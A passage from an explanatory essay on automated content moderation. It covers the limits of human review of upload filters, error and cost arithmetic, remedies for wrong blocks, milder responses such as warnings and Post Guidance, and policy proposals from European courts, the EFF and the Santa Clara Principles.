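Laws often rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The EU's terrorist content regulation, for example, requires human oversight and verification where appropriate when a host uses automated tools. Ben Green studied 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them, and argued that the policies make faulty software look acceptable without fixing it. Green studied government algorithms, but moderators face the same difficulties, usually with less time.

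Reviewers can defer to the machine, especially when they see its score first. People also overlook things they rarely encounter. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A moderator whose queue is 90% real violations may similarly overlook a rare lawful post. Moderators judge meaning as well as search images, so their miss rates won't match these exactly.

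Even slightly careless review loses much of its value. If reviewers clear nine in ten of the wrong flags from the filter with 32% precision, its precision rises to 83%, but if they clear only half, it rises to 49% and most blocked posts are still lawful. Spending a minute on each flagged post instead of ten seconds would take six times as long, about 24,500 hours per 100 million uploads.

A platform can measure how careful its reviewers are by adding posts with known answers to the queue. If a reviewer upholds the filter's block on 60 of 200 planted lawful posts, the review misses about three in ten of the filter's mistakes. The platform can also give reviewers the caption, the surrounding posts and enough time, and stop rewarding speed alone. An auditor could run the same test without telling the company which posts were planted.

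Platforms may prefer to use a second AI model as the reviewer. This is quicker than human review and spares people from seeing disturbing material, but it helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label. If both models mislabel a protest as a riot, their agreement makes the mistake look more certain.

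### Repairing a mistake for everyone

A platform should record which list entry caused each block. When an appeal reveals a wrong entry, the platform can then delete it, restore every post it stopped and notify the users who posted them, including those who never complained. In the Colombian police cartoon case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess any image in its bank that leads to many successful appeals. A platform could automate this by suspending an entry after, say, ten successful appeals in a row. Since 98% of appeals over the cartoon succeeded, this rule would have stopped its automatic removal long before the 215th appeal.

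A classifier is harder to correct than a blocklist because no single entry causes its mistakes. Engineers can add a wrongly blocked post to the training data, retrain the model and test it for new mistakes. They can also run the new version on recently blocked posts and have people check the ones it would now allow. This requires the platform to keep blocked posts for some months, which reduces users' privacy, and the law may forbid keeping some of them for this purpose.

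Compensating authors for wrong blocks would give the company a financial reason to avoid them. YouTube already does something similar with advertising income. If an uploader promptly disputes a Content ID claim, YouTube holds the income and pays it to whoever wins. A blocked video earns no income to hold, so somebody else would have to compensate its author.

If a platform owed $1 for each wrong block, the filter in the example would cost it $995,000 per 100 million uploads, and cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would save it almost $900,000. But paying only users who win appeals would give the platform a reason to make appeals harder, and some people would post harmless lookalikes to collect the money. A regulator could avoid both problems by charging the platform according to the error rate in an independent sample, though this wouldn't compensate the users whose posts were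 wrongly blocked.

### Milder responses than blocking

A filter's mistakes matter less if it takes a milder step than blocking, such as limiting a post's reach or warning the writer before publication.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a randomised experiment in which Twitter prompted users to reconsider a draft reply when a classifier judged it offensive. Users could still post the reply. The group that received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Out of every 100 prompted tweets, writers sent 69 unchanged, abandoned 9 and revised 22, though only about eight of the revisions were less offensive. Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and their prompted tweets drew fewer offensive replies.

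Reddit tested a different version, Post Guidance, which Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues evaluated in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). Volunteer moderators write rules that run while somebody is drafting a post. A rule might show a message if the title lacks a required tag, block the post until the writer fixes the problem, or flag it for review. The randomised experiment covered 97,616 people in 33 communities over 63 days. In the group that received guidance, more posts were still up after 72 hours, moderators had fewer reports to review, and posts got more engagement. The guidance didn't change how much people posted afterwards, and it worked about equally well for newcomers and experienced members.

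Post Guidance can be a strict upload filter, since some of its rules prevent submission. It helps writers by explaining the problem while they can still fix it. This works well for a missing tag or a banned link, but a journalist can't fix a rule that wrongly flags a report on an extremist group as propaganda. The communities that used it had also chosen to take part, so their moderators may have written better rules than a company would write for all its users.

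The table shows the results of different responses to the 1.47 million posts flagged by the filter with 32% precision. The results are calculated on the assumption that human reviewers clear nine in ten wrong flags and uphold all correct ones, and that people react to warnings as Twitter's users did.

| Response | Permitted posts lost | Forbidden posts published |
|---|---|---|
| Block automatically | 995,000 | 0 |
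| Hold until a person has checked | 99,500 | 0 |
| Warn the writer | About 90,000 | About 432,000, of which 38,000 are milder |
| Label or put behind a warning screen | 0 | 475,000 |

Warnings preserve most lawful posts but stop few forbidden ones. They suit insults, where the writer may be angry for only a moment, but are useless against scammers. The number of lawful posts that users abandon after a warning is also uncertain, since users whose posts are harmless might be more likely to ignore the warning or more easily frightened by it.

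Holding a post protects lawful speech only if the hold is short. A platform could set a time limit after which a post appears automatically unless a person has decided to block it. Delays would then be a problem for the platform as well as the user, because the platform would have to hire enough reviewers or let unreviewed posts through. A two-hour limit would preserve most of the news value of the woman's protest clip. A suspected child abuse image, however, should stay hidden until a person has looked at it.

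A warning screen suits graphic footage that may be evidence, since people can still find it and decide whether to watch. Limiting reach can slow a false rumour without silencing its author. But an author whose post gets few views can't easily tell whether the platform limited it or nobody was interested, so clear notice is at least as necessary for limited reach as it is for a block.

### Can safeguards make blocking acceptable?

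Opinions differ on whether better oversight is enough. The European courts think strict safeguards can make a filter lawful, and Vargas Penagos works out what the courts' requirements would mean for upload filters. One advantage of this approach is that it applies to filters platforms already use. A proposal to ban most of them failed in the European Parliament. The approach also lets judges treat a spam filter differently from a filter for political speech. Its weakness is that existing safeguards are mostly procedural. A company can publish an error rate, pay for an audit and answer every complaint even if its filter is wrong more often than right.

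Others would let filters block only known illegal files. This is close to the European Parliament's position on searching private messages. Matching files against a verified list applies decisions that people have already made, and it rarely makes the kind of mistake that classifiers make. But the rule would let every new child abuse image through. It would also stop platforms from using classifiers against spam and scams, and both would flood their services.

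Matching uploads against a list would still block a news report that shows a propaganda clip on the list, so a better version of the rule would cover only files that are unlawful whatever the caption says, such as verified child abuse images. Intimate images shared without consent are close to this category, though the person depicted may have agreed to one publication and not another. The rule could also apply only to filters that the law requires, which would leave platforms free to filter spam.

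Llansó's objection applies however accurate a filter becomes, since the public still can't see what it blocks or argue about whether the rule is right. Independent sampling partly answers the objection, because reviewers can report what kinds of posts a filter stops and researchers can study them, but the author still has no audience. The objection can't be decisive in every case, because few people would publish a verified child abuse image so that the public could debate it. It works better as a reason to require anyone who wants to block a post to prove that a milder response would fail.

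The EFF's July 2026 recommendations combine elements of these views. In 2020 the EFF asked for the pandemic's automated moderation to be temporary, and by 2026 it accepted that this moderation had become permanent. In the 2026 post, York and McSherry ask companies to use software to help human moderators, not replace them, and to be open about when and how they use it. They also ask companies to audit it regularly for bias, particularly in languages with little training data and in conflict zones, to have people decide appeals promptly, to publish human rights impact assessments, and to hold outside suppliers to the same standards. They say lawmakers should avoid requiring automated moderation, whether openly or in effect, and should not dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

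The recommendations also draw on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that allow automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the system's quality and accuracy. As with Ofcom's criteria, no one can check whether a filter meets this standard without a numerical threshold. A company could voluntarily set one for each rule and language, publish the sample used to test the filter against it, and turn off automatic blocking wherever the filter fell short.

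A legislature could make that a condition for filters that companies choose to run, without requiring anyone to install one. This would respect the EFF's objection to mandates and still give auditors something to measure. The risk, which Green identified, is that an official standard makes blocking look more acceptable than it is. A filter that meets a 90% precision standard can still block one lawful post for every nine forbidden ones, and if the rule it enforces is bad, meeting the standard doesn't make the blocks less harmful.
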